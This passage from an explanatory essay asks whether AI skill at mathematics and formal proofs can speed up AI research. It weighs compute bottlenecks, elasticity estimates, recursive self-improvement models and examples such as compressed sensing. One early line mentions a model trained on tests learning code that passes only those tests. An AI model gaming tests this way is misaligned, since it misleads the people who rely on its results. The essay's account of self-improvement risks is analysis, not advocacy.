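The specification would have to account for how computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A faster program often adds numbers in a different order, so its results may differ slightly from the original's. Someone must decide how large a difference is acceptable before a prover can show that the new program stays within it.

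Formal proofs could also provide a better reward for training models to program. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that works only on those tests, whereas a proof covers every input. But this again requires an exact specification.

Tudor Achim, chief executive of Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, said in 2025 that the system guarantees answers without hallucinations in the quantitative subjects it covers. Lean can support that guarantee for formal proofs, but it cannot ensure that a user's question was translated correctly into formal terms. Aristotle may also fail to find a proof, as the earlier test on software showed.

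Even a complete proof that a training program meets its specification would not show that the trained model is good, because nobody can yet state, in terms a prover could use, what makes a model good.

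## Where does AI progress still depend on experiment?

The only reliable way to find out how well a new AI design or training method will work is still to train a network and test it. Mathematical skill can help researchers choose what to train, so they may need fewer runs. How much this would speed up AI progress depends on how far thinking can replace computing, and attempts to measure that have given contradictory answers.

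### Training runs as experiments

In principle, the outcome of a training run follows from the network's design, its data and its starting weights, much as a theorem follows from axioms. But nobody knows a much shorter way to work it out than doing the training.

Researchers can often extrapolate how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed this problem in an essay on 22 November 2026, using cross-entropy loss, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a fixed sample of its own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens,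 and a loss of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between two.

Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones. The Geek's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*, a report in Russian, adds that OpenAI's models had begun to improve markedly at mathematics and cybersecurity at a certain level of training, and that the developers hadn't known which abilities would emerge. So even the mathematical skill that the general claim relies on was discovered partly by experiment.

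Experiments also take up most of the computing that AI companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% went to training that didn't directly produce a released model, though the estimate doesn't show how much of that tested new designs.

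A company can't always shorten a training run by buying more chips. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. A run of a million two-second steps lasts about 23 days. More chips can make each step faster, but only up to a point. The chips also need buildings and electricity, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

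### If deduction took no time

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra agents can speed up a proof search, also applies to research as a whole. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for deduction and five for training runs. If AI made the deduction instant, the project would go twice as fast. If deduction took nine of the ten weeks, making it instant would leave only one week of training runs, and the project would go ten times as fast.

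The gain is smaller if deduction becomes faster but still takes time. If AI did the nine weeks of deduction ten times as fast, deduction would take 0.9 weeks and the whole project 1.9 weeks, making research 5.3 times as fast.

Mathematics is also only part of the work between runs. Researchers write code, read results and discuss what to try next. If proofs and calculations take up a tenth of the total time, making them instant would speed up research by only 11%.

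Waiting matters even more when each improvement in AI helps produce the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement makes research more productive, and the possibility that development loses part of the gain. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 10% more productive than the last. If a generation takes a month, productivity triples in a year. If training and testing stretch each generation to six months, it rises by only 21%.

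These calculations assume researchers keep working the same way. If thinking required almost no resources, they would probably think longer before each run and do fewer runs.

### Can thought replace computing?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between thought and computing is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thought can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing caps progress however much thought people or machines add.

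A common formula shows the difference. Let *K* be the amount of computing and *L* the amount of thought, both measured relative to today's. If the two matter equally, then:

speed of progress = (½ × *K*ʳ + ½ × *L*ʳ), raised to the power 1/*r*

Here *r* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. With *K* fixed at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times as much thought | Highest possible speed |
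|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 32 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half deduction, so the limit is again 2. The row for an elasticity of 1 uses a limiting form of the formula.

Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of computing would soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only sixfold. Such studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about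 twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson guesses that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1, which means progress could be capped at 32 times today's speed or have no cap.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each for one company in one year. If a company can easily replace thought with computing, it should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

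The results depend on what counts as the input. If the input is computing itself, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make thought and computing substitutes. At that elasticity, when the price of computing halves relative to wages, companies buy about six times as much of it per employee, so their spending on computing triples relative to their spending on wages.

But training runs have also grown, so an experiment close to the size of the largest models has become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these near-full-size experiments as the input, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without more large experiments.

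In their model, AI can set off explosive growth if thought and computing are substitutes, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the two are complements, AI can do this only if ideas become easier to find so fast that human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves, which their paper considers implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much as its final training runs. The two figures may classify unreleased models differently, but the gap is so large that a constant ratio is hard to trust. A constant ratio also implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and this assumption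 could badly distort the estimate of −0.10.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't stable either. In one of the paper's checks, with the price of computing calculated differently, it fell to 0.89. At that value, thought and computing would be weak complements instead of substitutes.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. If its efficiency more than doubles, the returns are above 1 and progress can speed itself up. Their estimates of the returns are about 0.95 for OpenAI and mostly above 1 when based on counts of published papers. But these figures assume that all the inputs grow together. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the amount of thought raises research effort by only 26%. This cuts the returns to a third, which puts all their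 central estimates below 1.

The same article proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be guesses, but informed by the managers' knowledge of how their companies work.

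### The dispute over self-improvement

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made this argument more urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. In a remark quoted by Understanding AI, he compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That level of enrichment is too low for a weapon, but the same process might soon produce one.

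Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). He argues that AI already has enough raw intelligence for other fields and instead needs specialist knowledge, context and know-how. But if so, more raw intelligence may not help much until models also gain these, and in AI research much of the know-how comes from running experiments.

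Yudkowsky is right that people can test whether one AI system is better than another, at least on tasks with clear scores. But testing a new training method costs far more than testing a proof. If one attempt at a proof costs $100, a company can make 100,000 attempts for $10 million. If each trial of a training method costs $1 million, the same money pays for ten. A system that learns by trial and error therefore gets far less feedback on training methods than on proofs. Some changes, such as a faster program for one step of training, are much cheaper to test, and AlphaEvolve has already found several of these.

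Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI was already improving fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimated that algorithms that need half as much computing raise a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is enough to double the efficiency of the algorithms again and keep the process going.

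One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit, and sixteen increases of 9% compound to a factor of about four. At that rate, a doubling in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 47%, then 24%, then 13%, so the gains shrink unless people keep adding researchers or computing power.

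The real figure could be lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their own productivity and because engineering productivity isn't the same as research output. But the average also hides any recent increase. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been rising and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

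They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate on a narrow range of easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and software, than on all tasks. Progress on these tasks may come in spurts. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, after which further gains have to come from somewhere else.

Pachocki expects that AI could help find better ways to train models as soon as 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports his warning that the technology might then advance faster than researchers can monitor and understand it. But Exame reports that he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. His explanation is significant because he wrote two days after the Riemann announcement and could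 see his own company's results.

Theory hasn't settled the question. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated AI research could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects of better technology: it lets a company get more AI research from each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it describes when AI can replace human researchers, not whether the AI would have enough computing to test its ideas.

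### Theorems and nature

In the natural sciences, Kelly's point about the collider still holds, because a theorem about an equation can't show whether nature obeys that equation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, shows that the speed in an idealized fluid can grow without limit. Real water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it accurately before that happens.

A committee of physicists checked OpenAI's proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the problem's official statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely accurately, so the proof adds little to the evidence that the theory describes real particles.

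Witten thinks the second part of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, would matter more to physicists. A proof might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Physicists already know from experiments that quarks do this, so a proof would add understanding rather than a new observation. He guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

Witten's comments on the first part also support the case for AI. OpenAI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled mathematicians delayed the result by about three decades, and AI could remove that kind of delay.

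Mathematics can also reduce the number of measurements a science needs. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Patients used to lie still in the machine for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers developed a method called compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from far fewer samples than people had thought necessary.

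For example, suppose an image consists of 1,000 numbers, all zero except one. Measuring them one at a time could take 1,000 measurements, but a machine that measures sums needs only two. It measures the sum of all the numbers, then the sum after multiplying each number by its position. If the first sum is 5 and the second is 2,060, the nonzero number must be 5 and its position 2,060 / 5 = 412.

An MRI scanner also measures weighted sums over a whole image. Real images are more complicated, but relatively few numbers can describe most of them, for example by recording where the brightness changes. Compressed sensing uses this to fill in what the scanner didn't measure.

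The method assumes that only one of the image's 1,000 numbers is nonzero. If the image actually had a 2 at position 100 and a 3 at position 200, the two sums would be 5 and 800, and the calculation would wrongly give a single 5 at position 160. Nothing in the two measurements would reveal the mistake. Someone must therefore find out what real images are like before relying on the method, and the patient still has to be in the scanner, though for less time.

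### Small runs in place of large ones

AI researchers can save computing in a similar way, by testing an idea on small models and extrapolating. If a test at a thousandth of full size is enough, they can run 1,000 tests with the computing needed for one full-size run. Davidson also suggests that large numbers of AI researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. There is some evidence that AI can help with such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

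More efficient algorithms also let companies run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. But companies usually use better methods to build more capable models, and full-size tests of those models still take as much computing as before.

Davidson replies that full-size tests can't be essential, because the number the world could run fell over the previous ten years while algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection. But research computing was growing quickly then, so the record doesn't show what would happen if it stopped growing and only the amount of thought increased.

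Extrapolating from smaller tests also doesn't produce lasting acceleration by itself. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold saving makes research faster but doesn't change the conditions for explosive growth. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that tests could keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

Some results may not appear in small tests. If an ability emerges only when the loss falls to about 0.7, as Pachocki suggests may happen, researchers can't observe it in a small model whose loss never gets that low.

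A simulation of a cell or a fluid can be wrong because it leaves out something that matters in nature. A small training run is a real network learning from real data, so the main doubt is whether the result holds at a larger size. This makes it easier to replace large experiments with small ones in AI research than in biology.

The difference helps less once a system has to work outside the data centre. Forethought argues that a method developed in a data centre for learning from fewer examples would very likely work on real-world tasks too, and that the AI could use some of those tasks to check and improve the method. This is plausible for a general learning method, but the checks are still experiments, and some, such as drug trials, are slow.
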